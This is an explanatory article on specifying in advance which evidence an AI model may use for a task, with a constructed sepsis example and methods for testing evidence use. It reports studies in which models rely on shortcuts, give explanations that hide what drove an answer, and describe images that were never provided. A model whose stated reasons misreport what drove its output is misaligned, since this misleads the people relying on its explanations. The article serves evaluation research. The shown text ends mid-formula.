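# Specifying in advance which evidence an AI system ought to use for each task

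## What does it mean to specify an AI system's evidence in advance?

A reference specification is a document that states which inputs should influence an AI system's answer on a particular task, in which direction, and which inputs should have no influence. People who know the task write it: physicians for a diagnostic model, lawyers for a model that sorts legal claims, engineers for a model that monitors a machine. Testers then compare the model's behavior with the specification.

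Specifying evidence in advance addresses a weakness in ordinary testing. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, but a correct answer does not show what the model relied on. The model may have used a shortcut, an input that predicts the right answer in the test data for reasons unrelated to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of an image classifier that recognizes cows on grassland but fails when they stand elsewhere, because it relied on the grass.

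Models can answer some medical benchmark questions correctly by using evidence they ought not to use. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on multiple-choice medical questions that come with an image. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the full question, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options. The accuracy without the image proves little by itself, since the text of a medical question often contains valid clinical information. In a more informative second experiment, they took 306 questions in which the correct option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the others and edited the options to remove that difference, keeping the medical content and the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points, which suggests that the models had sometimes relied on a cue no physician would accept as a reason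 for a diagnosis.

### Available, used and cited evidence

Available evidence is whatever the input contains. Used evidence is the part of the input that, when changed, changes the model's output. Cited evidence is the evidence mentioned in the model's explanation. The three are easy to confuse, and experiments have shown several ways they can differ.

Models can cite evidence they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images that nobody had attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. Four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six standard benchmarks without the images, and their descriptions of the missing images read just like descriptions of real ones.

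A model can also use evidence that it does not cite. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. In 100 trials, it picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model picked the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

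Models also sometimes cite evidence they did not use. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 medical exam questions, then deleted each concept from the question in turn and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts, which probably understates how many the models used. When two findings each suffice for a diagnosis, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, although the model may well have used both. Deletions changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues attribute this difference to shortcuts, but the same redundancy could explain it.

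With reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer, even "cited" is ambiguous, because the intermediate text can mention evidence that the answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the model. In 55.4% of them, the intermediate text mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither the intermediate text nor the answer mentioned it.

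Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had no part in the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot test faithfulness by judging how good an explanation looks.

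To find out whether a model complies with a specification, a tester has to compare the specification with the evidence the model used. Comparing it with the evidence the model cites measures something else, which can still be useful. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) deliberately scores how closely the claims in an explanation match criteria that experts have approved. In its illustration, two models correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, and the other cites a temperature of 102°F and a raised heart rate. The second explanation scores higher, but the score does not show whether temperature affected the prediction.

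An explanation can be faithful even when the model relied on unacceptable evidence. For example, if a model chose an answer option because of its length, an explanation that named the length would be faithful, but the reason would still be bad. Someone therefore has to state what counts as a good reason.

### The parts of a specification

Specifying evidence in advance starts with defining the task, including what the model predicts, for whom, at what moment and from which record. The next step is to divide the input into evidence units, which are separable pieces such as a symptom, a paragraph of facts or a sensor reading. A unit is useful if a tester can change it without changing the rest. Inferred diagnoses make poor units because they are part of the conclusion. In a worked example from Bolla and colleagues, two of the five concepts the model cited were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism,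 which it had inferred from a newborn's physical findings.

Each unit gets a role:

- Required: the output has to respond to it.
- Permitted: the output may respond to it, and nobody counts it as a fault if it doesn't.
- Irrelevant: it has no bearing on the task, so the output should stay where it is.
- Prohibited: it must not influence the answer even if it predicts the outcome.

Testers check irrelevant and prohibited units in the same way, by changing them and seeing whether the model's output changes. If the output depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which a record lists the vital signs, the model is merely unstable. But reacting to a prohibited input may make a model more accurate, which gives its developers a motive to excuse the failure.

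For required and permitted units, the specification also gives the expected direction, meaning whether a higher value should raise or lower the output. The last part is a tolerance, the amount of movement (or lack of it) that testers will accept before they record a violation. Without tolerances, either every model or no model would fail, because outputs can vary from run to run and no finite test can establish that an input has no influence.

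*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a related idea, context specification, in which organizations decide what an evaluation should measure before anyone designs it, such as whether a hiring tool saves staff time. A reference specification is narrower because it concerns the inputs behind each answer.

### A constructed example: predicting sepsis

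The specification below is a made-up example. No hospital uses it, and its numbers have no clinical authority. The task is to use the electronic record to estimate, every hour, an adult inpatient's probability of developing sepsis within the next 12 hours. Testers change one unit at a time and hold the others fixed.

| Evidence unit | Role | Expected direction | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Required | Risk rises as temperature moves away from normal, up or down | Going from 37.0 to 39.5°C adds at least 2 percentage points |
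| Heart rate | Permitted | Faster means higher risk | No minimum effect; a faster rate lowers the risk by no more than 1 point |
| Lactate value | Required where a result exists | Higher means higher risk | Going from 1 to 4 mmol/L adds at least 5 points |
| Hospital ward code | Prohibited | None | Any change of code moves the risk by no more than 0.5 points |
| Insurance status | Prohibited | None | Any change of status moves the risk by no more than 0.5 points |

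The specification permits the model to use heart rate but doesn't require it, because pain also raises heart rate and some common heart drugs keep it low.

The exact wording of the lactate row matters because a lactate value and an order for a lactate test are separate evidence units. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, so its value reflects the patient's condition, while the order reflects what the clinician suspects. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of a widely used commercial model at four US health systems and treated a lactate order as a sign that staff had already recognized possible sepsis. They also suggest that using antibiotics as predictors may have contributed to the first version's poor performance. Their definition of a sepsis case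 includes antibiotic treatment among the criteria for suspected infection, so a model that takes antibiotic orders as input is almost being given part of the outcome it is meant to predict.

The ward code is the hardest row to defend, because it does help predict sepsis. Hospitals sort patients into wards by how ill they are. A code for intensive care means that somebody has already judged the patient to be in danger, and sepsis will be more common there than on a maternity ward. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) measured how well this kind of information can predict disease. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the chest X-rays from one hospital system and 1.2% of those from another. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (the AUC is a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is a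 perfect ranking of sick patients above healthy ones).

They then built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospital systems. When both systems had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from a third. When the rate was 9.9% at one and 0.1% at the other, its score rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the same two systems but fell to 0.641 at the third.

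One reason to exclude the ward code is that its meaning is local and changes when the hospital reorganizes its wards. Another, which would hold even if every hospital used identical codes, is that the staff already know which ward the patient is on. A model that relies on the code repeats their earlier judgment, and it will tend to underrate the risk to a patient who develops sepsis on an orthopedic ward, where a warning would be most useful. Zech and colleagues make the same point about chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model may learn to detect the tube and do well at many hospitals, but miss the untreated patient in the emergency department.

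One can reasonably object that the rate of sepsis on a ward is real information that a good clinician would take into account, and a different group of experts might mark the code as permitted. Deleting the code from the record does not necessarily keep a system from using the same information, because other inputs can serve as proxies for it. In the same study, for example, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency ones without an error in 6,254 test images.

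Insurance status is on the list for a different reason, the judgment that how a patient pays should not affect how closely staff watch them. That judgment would apply even if insurance status predicted sepsis at every hospital in the country.

### One document for the task, or one for each case

The sepsis table is a task-level specification, written once and applied to every patient. A case-level specification covers a single case. For example, a physician might mark the findings in one patient's record that ought to settle the diagnosis.

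Havaldar and colleagues chose task-level criteria because annotations of individual cases don't carry over to new ones. One of their criteria for sepsis is that an age over 65 makes rapid progression more likely, and a tester can apply it to any number of new patients. But task-level criteria take less account of context. Wang and colleagues point out that a chest tube may be the finding one question asks about but give away the answer to another, so they decide item by item whether a cue is legitimate. A task-level document can only approximate this with conditions, such as "where a result exists" in the lactate row.

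Marking evidence case by case came first. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected rationales, the parts of an input that a person or a method marks as the reason for an answer. People highlighted the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. The researchers deleted those phrases to produce weaker copies of each review, then trained a classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Their aim was to learn more from less data, not to audit, but they also found that annotators can agree that a phrase is relevant and disagree about which verdict it supports. Four phrases that one annotator marked as grounds for a positive verdict overlapped with phrases another marked as grounds for a negative one.

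The passages people mark as the evidence a model ought to use are a poor guide to what it does use. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) gave models only the marked passages from six datasets and found that these were often not enough to reproduce the models' predictions on the full text.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the marking around and used it to constrain the model. For each training example, a mask A has the value 1 at every input that should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimizes

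total loss = prediction error + λ₁ · Σ (A · g)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

where g is the gradient at each input, roughly how strongly the model's output reacts to a small change there, θ stands for the model's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. Where A is 0 the middle term vanishes and the model is free. Where A is 1, any sensitivity costs something.

They tried this on images of handwritten digits with a gray patch in one corner. The shade of the patch encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the mask, the network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With the patches masked, it scored about 96% in the test, the same level it reached on ordinary digits. The experiment shows that training can enforce a specification, but not that experts can write one, because the researchers planted the patches themselves and knew exactly where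 to put the mask.

The mask can also only mark an input as irrelevant, and can't specify whether a relevant input should raise or lower the prediction. Ross and colleagues open their paper with a case where that direction matters. A model for pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. Asthma is plainly relevant, so masking it would have been the wrong repair. They left specifying positive and negative directions to future work.

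### What freezing adds

Ross and colleagues offer another method for cases where nobody has specified the right evidence. They train a series of models, penalizing each for relying on the same evidence as earlier ones. An expert then reviews the models and picks the one that relies on the best evidence, judging that evidence after seeing how the models use it.

A frozen specification is fixed and dated before anyone sees the results of the model under test. Suppose a test then shows that changing the ward code moves the predicted risk by four points. The developer can reply that the ward is a fair indication of how ill the patient is, and without a dated document, an auditor who half agrees may let it pass. If the specification already excludes the ward code, the developer can make the same argument, and may be right, but has to make it as a request to change an existing rule. Scientists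 preregister their hypotheses for much the same reason.

The date does not make the document correct or complete. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards, by going through images by hand, that the emergency department's scanners stored X-rays with the colors inverted. A panel of physicians would have been very unlikely to put that on a list of prohibited inputs beforehand. The date also does not show that a second panel would have written the same list. Researchers who study that question often report kappa, which measures how much raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

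## When is an input legitimate evidence?

Experts who assign roles to evidence units need a standard for acceptable inputs. An input may be acceptable because it predicts the outcome, because it causes the outcome, because it results from the outcome (as a symptom does), because the profession accepts it, or because the law permits it. These standards often lead to the same decision, but four rows of the constructed sepsis table show how they can conflict. "Disease" here includes the infection that is turning into sepsis.

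| Evidence unit | Predictor of sepsis | Cause of the disease | Effect of the disease | Acceptable to clinicians | Lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lactate value | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital ward code | Yes | Slightly, if patients there have more catheters | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Insurance status | Possibly | Possibly, if it delays care | No | No | Depends on the country |

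A rule that admitted only causes would exclude temperature and lactate, the two inputs the specification requires. Diagnosis works largely from effects, so the rule is wrong for this task. It would suit a hospital that wanted to know what to change to prevent sepsis. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, warn against confusing these two purposes. Treating a symptom can change a model's output without changing the medical condition.

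Predictive value alone is too loose a standard, because it admits the ward code and would also admit the length of an answer option in a medical exam. Professional acceptance excludes answer length, but it changes over time. Physicians long accepted race as an input to equations that estimate kidney function, and many later stopped. Legality excludes very little. A model may lawfully react to the order in which a record lists the vital signs, even though that order is no reason to expect sepsis.

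Machine learning researchers disagree in much the same way. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviews the standards that 287 papers apply to "spurious" correlations, the ones a model should not use. In 44% of the papers, the standard was whether a correlation holds on new data; in 36%, whether it is relevant to the task; in 28%, whether it is harmful; and in 18%, whether a human would use it. Some papers applied more than one standard. An input can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a faint pattern in an X-ray can be relevant even if no human would notice it.

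A specification is therefore more useful if it records the reason for each role, because the reason determines what kind of evidence could later show that the role was wrong.

### Inputs that help without predicting anything

Experts tend to judge inputs one at a time, by asking how each is related to the outcome. That can go wrong when an input is useful only because of what it reveals about another input. Statisticians call one important kind a suppressor variable. Suppose a model has to estimate a signal s from two measurements:

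x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

where n is noise that is independent of s. The second measurement has no correlation with s and is useless by itself. But subtracting it from the first leaves exactly s, so the best predictor is x₁ − x₂. If s is 3 and n is 5, the measurements are 8 and 5, and the difference is 3.

The gain can be large. From x₁ alone, the best linear predictor explains this share of the variance of s:

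Var(s) / (Var(s) + Var(n))

The share is one half when the signal and noise have equal variances, and one fifth when the noise has four times the variance of the signal. With both measurements, the share is always 1. An expert who lists only inputs related to the outcome would wrongly forbid x₂.

Forbidding x₂ also makes the model depend more on the noise. The output x₁ − x₂ is uncorrelated with n. If s and n have equal variances, the output of a model restricted to x₁ has a correlation of about 0.71 with n, the same as with s.

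Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a simplified medical example. A patient has eaten breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, and the reading G follows

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate that morning, so C alone says nothing about Y. But C affects what the reading means. Under this equation, a reading of 130 makes diabetes more than 99% probable if C was 20, and far less than 1% probable if C was 110.

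Haufe and colleagues give age as another example. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need a patient's age to interpret a blood pressure reading, even for a disease that is equally common at all ages. Similarly, physicians listing the signs of sepsis for the specification could easily leave out prescriptions for beta blockers, heart drugs that keep the pulse low. A heart rate of 95 is more worrying in a patient who takes them, whether or not such patients develop sepsis more often.

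Some written rules would already exclude suppressors. *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches*, a review of 37 studies, rates a study as having a high risk of shortcut learning if its model takes age, sex or body mass index as a direct input. This rule sensibly guards against models that predict glucose levels from a person's general characteristics. But it would also give a high-risk rating to a model that used body mass index only to correct the optical signal for differences in tissue.

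### What would make an explanation correct?

Suppressors can also make attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to an output, misleading. Haufe and colleagues (last revised April 2026) propose that, at minimum, a method should give importance only to inputs that are statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property. Many popular methods lack it because they give importance to suppressors. An auditor who sees a high score for gender in a hiring model may conclude that the model favors one gender, when it may be using gender to remove irrelevant variation from another measurement.

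One objection is that the model x₁ − x₂ does respond to x₂, so a method that gave x₂ no importance would conceal this. Stating the question explicitly largely resolves the dispute. A tester who wants to know what the model computes should count x₂, but an expert who wants to know which inputs carry information about the outcome should not, at least when considering x₂ alone. Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can serve every purpose, and they mainly demand that researchers state the question formally before designing a method to answer it.

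Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, makes a similar demand for models that write text. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" into French. One attribution method traces the word "noir" mainly to the French words already written if those can receive a score, and mainly to "black" if only the English words can. Nguyen argues that the scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies, among other things, which output they explain, what is held constant and which inputs can receive a score.

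It isn't enough to check whether each input is associated with the outcome by itself, either. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows why with restaurant reviews. Suppose reviewers use negation half the time, in favorable and unfavorable reviews alike, so that "was not disappointing" is as common as "was great". Then neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the verdict by itself, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe try to make the same point with an outcome that is the product of two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their example doesn't work, because learning that one input is 1 raises the probability of a positive outcome from 1/4 to 1/2. It does work if the inputs are −1 and +1.

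Their own remedy is to measure an input's importance while setting the other inputs by intervention, instead of just observing them. This requires a causal diagram, which has to come from knowledge of the subject. In the diabetes example, their method gives breakfast no importance. This is correct in that breakfast doesn't raise the risk of diabetes, but a doctor who concluded that there was no need to ask the patient about breakfast would misread the test.

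When two reports conflict, the sources' records of past accuracy show which report deserves more weight, though not which answer is true. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 language models conflicting reports and then swapped the two sources' records. GPT-6 Sol always identified the more reliable source, and the swap moved its choices by 100 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. Changing the order of the text moved the choices of an earlier model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 43.7 points. A specification for this task would require the model to use the sources' records and ignore the order of the text. Simple correlations between each input and the correct answer could not justify this distinction, because neither input favors one answer by itself.

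### Proxies and permitted paths

A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a prohibited or unmeasured one. For example, a chest X-ray can be a proxy for age. *RoentMod* explains that models can accurately estimate age, sex and body size from such images. Since an enlarged heart is more common in older people, a model may diagnose it partly from other signs of age.

A specification can't prohibit all proxies, because nearly every useful input carries some information about age, sex or income. There is also no agreed narrower definition of a proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) compares definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that none is clearly right.

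*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a stricter definition by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, in which a proxy predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic is causally linked to that outcome, possibly through something nobody measured. The same idea could be applied to insurance status. If people without insurance seek treatment late and therefore develop sepsis more often, a model may use postcodes to infer who is uninsured, which would make postcode a proxy. Postcode would not be a proxy if it predicted sepsis only because of a local outbreak, even if many people in the area were uninsured, though the correlations could look the same in both cases.

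Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, suggest judging the paths by which a protected attribute influences a decision. In their example, Berkeley admitted women at a lower overall rate than men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their rate was slightly higher than men's. Gender therefore influenced admission through the choice of department. Anyone who considers that influence acceptable can treat department as a "resolving variable", one that the protected attribute affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Discrimination remains unresolved if any causal path from the attribute to the decision does not pass through a resolving variable.

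Accepting a variable as resolving is a moral and factual judgment. Someone who thought that the university had steered women toward the competitive departments would have good reason to reject department choice as a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables, no test based only on the observed data can always detect unresolved discrimination, because two causal structures can produce identical data when only one of them contains it. The data can be sufficient under some additional assumptions, but they argue that predictors often violate one of these. If they are right, collecting more records can't replace a written statement of which paths are acceptable.

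The sepsis specification implicitly treats lactate as a resolving variable. Its test changes only the insurance field, so if lack of insurance delays care and the delay raises lactate, the test does not measure that influence. This is reasonable, since a patient with high lactate is in danger whatever the cause. But the test would also not measure influence that passes through a postcode, so the experts have to judge each of the other inputs too.

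Removing a prohibited input can even preserve its influence. Suppose insured patients get more laboratory tests than equally ill uninsured patients, and a model treats the number of tests as a sign of severe illness. In the notation of Kilbertus and colleagues, P is the proxy (here, insurance status), X is a feature it affects (the number of tests), and A is a protected attribute behind both, such as race:

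X = α·A + β·P + noise

prediction = λ_P·P + λ_X·X

Substituting the first equation into the second shows that changing P by one unit changes the prediction by λ_P + λ_X·β in total. Deleting P from the model sets λ_P to 0, but the influence λ_X·β remains. Setting λ_P to −λ_X·β instead makes the total influence 0. The resulting model uses X − β·P, the same kind of subtraction as x₁ − x₂.

A tester who edited only the insurance field would record a violation, even though the model uses the field to cancel the effect of insurance. Kilbertus and colleagues need this correction only when the proxy affects another feature. Otherwise, they can leave the proxy out. The correction also depends on knowing β. If the experts' estimate of β is wrong, part of the influence remains or the model overcorrects. A blanket prohibition is easier to check, but it does not guarantee equal treatment.

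### A formal way to say that something must not matter

In Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, a spurious correlation is, informally, a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". They make the requirement precise with an idea called counterfactual invariance. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the entire input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

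f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of values z and z′, except in cases with probability zero. For example, if a different actor had starred in a film and the review were otherwise the same, a model should still classify the review as positive or negative in the same way.

This differs from editing one field, because X(z) includes all the consequences of changing Z. If a patient had been uninsured, she might have arrived a day later with a higher lactate value. A counterfactually invariant model would have to give her the same risk in both cases despite the difference in lactate, which few clinicians would want. The two tests agree when nothing else in the input depends on Z, such as when Z is the order in which a record lists the vital signs.

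Conversely, a model can fail a field-editing test and still be counterfactually invariant to the noise n. Editing x₂ alone changes the output of x₁ − x₂, so a model that computes this difference fails the test. But if the noise had been different, both measurements would have changed by the same amount and the output would have stayed the same. A model that uses only x₁ is not invariant to n.

Such cancellations are unusual. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that with discrete variables, in almost all causal models, a function is counterfactually invariant to Z only if it ignores every input that Z affects. If Z affects all of them, the only invariant functions give everyone the same answer. Race or poverty may influence nearly everything in a medical record, so requiring full invariance could leave a model with almost nothing to use. Experts who want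 to prohibit such an attribute usually have to let it influence the model through some paths.

Fawkes and Evans also show that ordinary statistics can reveal little about invariance. Suppose an alarm goes off for half of insured patients and half of uninsured patients. Insurance status may make no difference to any patient, or it may reverse the result for every patient, with the changes canceling out in the totals. Direct experiments on a model help because a tester can edit its inputs, but working out what X(z) would have contained still takes causal knowledge. Eisenstein likewise concludes that spurious correlations in language data can't be usefully defined without knowledge of the subject.

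### Real signals that experts did not know about

Experts' knowledge of a subject may be incomplete, and a model may find a real signal that none of them would have put in a specification. Knee pain is a plausible example. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In American data, the grade accounted for only 9% of the difference in reported pain between Black patients and others. A neural network trained to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays accounted for 43%, in a test on 1,295 patients who were not in its training data. Features that radiologists commonly measure explained 73% of the variation in the network's scores, but its developers could not identify what explained the rest.

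If radiologists had fixed a specification in advance that allowed only the established features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, the network would have violated it.

The argument for counting this as a violation starts with the difficulty of telling a discovery from a shortcut. Dartmouth Health researchers used knee X-rays from the same public collection to train networks that predicted whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, although nothing in a knee reveals either habit. The networks had picked up other patterns in the data, and the researchers warn in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* that such effects are difficult to remove. If accurate prediction were enough to excuse an unexpected input, no shortcut would count as a violation. Doctors also can't tell when an unidentified pattern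 will stop working, such as when the hospital buys a new scanner.

But a specification can contain its writers' mistakes. Haufe and colleagues point out that experts may reject a correct explanation because it involves a pattern they don't know. If every departure from the specification counts against a model, developers have a reason to build models that repeat the experts' errors. In the knee example, the patients harmed would be those whose pain the existing grade already fails to explain. The network's developers found that its scores still predicted pain after they controlled for race and socioeconomic status, and they found no sign that it relied on one recruitment site. But all the X-rays came from a single collection, so the result still needs a test on an independent population.

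Which argument is stronger depends on why the specification excludes the input. The sepsis specification excludes insurance status for an ethical reason, so discovering that it predicts sepsis would not justify including it. The ward code is excluded partly because its meaning varies between hospitals. Evidence that it worked across many hospitals would weaken that objection, but not the objection that it repeats the staff's earlier judgment. Nobody has yet judged whether an unknown pattern in a knee X-ray is legitimate evidence, so it makes little sense to treat it like either of these inputs.

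A better rule would be to record reliance on an unlisted input as a separate result, neither a pass nor a proven fault. The model would not comply with the existing specification, but the auditor would not have to call the new signal spurious. The developer could test the model on patients and scanners from elsewhere, and alter the suspected pattern while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. If these tests supported using the signal, the experts would have grounds to consider amending the specification.

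## How can one tell which evidence a model used?

Testers can check whether a model uses an evidence unit by changing the unit and seeing whether the output changes. They can delete it, give it a different value, or change several units together, and these methods sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Attribution methods condense many such changes into one score per input. Reading the model's stated reasons is the easiest but least reliable test, because it involves no changes to the evidence.

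### Deleting a unit

The simplest test deletes one unit, leaves the rest alone and records how far the output moves. Researchers call it leave-one-out. If v(N) is the output for the full input N, the effect of unit i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

For the five units in the constructed sepsis table, this takes six runs of the model per patient.

Leave-one-out can fail badly when two units carry the same information. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. One emergency note describes a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, both signs of a stroke, and also mentions that he wears reading glasses. One model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care, and deleting any single word changed this by less than 0.01. When the words were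 ranked by the size of this change, "droop" came just after "minutes" and just before "glasses". Taken literally, the result would mean that the model hardly used the signs of stroke.

This is partly due to the scale, because a probability close to 1 can't rise much further. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), have no upper limit. In an illustration of Delaunay's, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds substantially, from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The constructed sepsis table has a related problem. Its lactate row requires a higher lactate value to add at least 5 percentage points to a patient's risk, which is impossible if the risk is already 97%. Testers would have to apply that row only to patients with moderate risk, or the experts would have to state the tolerance in log-odds.

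Deleting words also makes a text look unlike the training data, so the model may be reacting to the oddity rather than to the loss of those words. Delaunay notes that a classifier can even use this difference to produce unbiased outputs on the unnatural inputs, so the test misses its bias.

A missing value in a medical record is informative. If nobody measured lactate, probably nobody suspected sepsis, so a model may infer from a deleted lactate value that the staff were not worried. Negative findings cause a similar problem. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) point out in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* that deleting "no chest pain" makes the finding unavailable but does not assert that the patient has chest pain. They therefore repeated their tests with hidden findings marked "not specified".

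### Swapping in a different value

A swap replaces the unit with a counterfactual value, such as a temperature of 37.0°C where the record had 39.5°C. The record stays complete, and the tester learns the direction of the effect as well as its size. A swap can therefore test a row specifying that higher lactate should mean higher risk, which deletion can't do.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used swaps to explain mistakes that models made on ordinary requests. One model, Gemma-3-27B, misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. The code returned values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two parameters were called "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

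One swap rarely shows which property of the old value mattered. The model might make the error only with those two words, or with any names that suggest a range. Karvonen and colleagues tried other names and found that "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

A tester also needs to make edits that ought to have no effect, to see how much the output changes anyway. Karvonen and colleagues mention that trivially rewording a request for a story can change the main character from Sarah to Anna. Without such controls, a tester could mistake this instability for reliance on the edited evidence.

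Swaps are harder in free text, where a fact often appears more than once. If the tester changes the temperature field to 37.0°C but a nurse's note still describes a fever, the record contradicts itself. The tester has to edit every mention, and the specification has to define the unit of evidence as the fact wherever it appears, not as a single field.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A case-level specification marks a set of findings in one record, so its testers need to test the set as a whole. Sufficiency is how far the marked evidence alone preserves the prediction, and comprehensiveness is how far removing it changes the prediction. In the version used by Carton and colleagues, where x is the full input, r the marked evidence and ŷ the model's original answer,

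sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ given x) − p(ŷ given only r))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(ŷ given x) − p(ŷ given x without r))

Suppose a physician marks temperature and lactate in a patient's record. The model gives sepsis a probability of 0.90 from the full record, 0.80 from the two marked findings alone, and 0.35 from the rest of the record. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.90, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Some researchers, including Delaunay, leave out the "1 −", so a lower sufficiency score is better in their version.

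These numbers mean little until one knows what the model does with an empty input. If it gives sepsis a probability of 0.30 from a blank record, no deletion can be expected to lower the prediction by much more than 0.60, and marking nothing at all would already earn a sufficiency of 0.40. Carton and colleagues rescale both scores against this baseline:

rescaled sufficiency = (0.90 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.83

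rescaled comprehensiveness = 0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92

The correction matters most when a model predicts that nothing is wrong. One of the models tested classified Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or harmless, with harmless as the default. For the comment "makes sense. have a good one.", the raw sufficiency was 0.971 and the comprehensiveness was 0.

An annotator's mistake can also cause a low score. In another comment, the annotator marked one insult and overlooked a second. The marked insult had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the remaining insult was enough to support the model's prediction. Sometimes the marked passage is too short. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) observes that "good" has a different effect after "not". A model needs the surrounding words to check for a "not", even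 when there isn't one.

Sufficiency can also test prohibitions. If the marked set r contains everything the specification permits or requires, keeping only r deletes all the irrelevant and prohibited units at once. A large fall in the prediction shows that the model relied on at least one of them. But the max(0, …) in the formula sets any rise to zero, so a prohibited input that had been lowering a patient's predicted risk would go unnoticed. Testers should therefore report the signed difference when checking prohibitions.

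### Evidence that works in combination

Some evidence matters only together with other evidence. Let v(T) be the model's output when only the units in the set T are present. The interaction effect of a set S is

I(S) = Σ over T⊆S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

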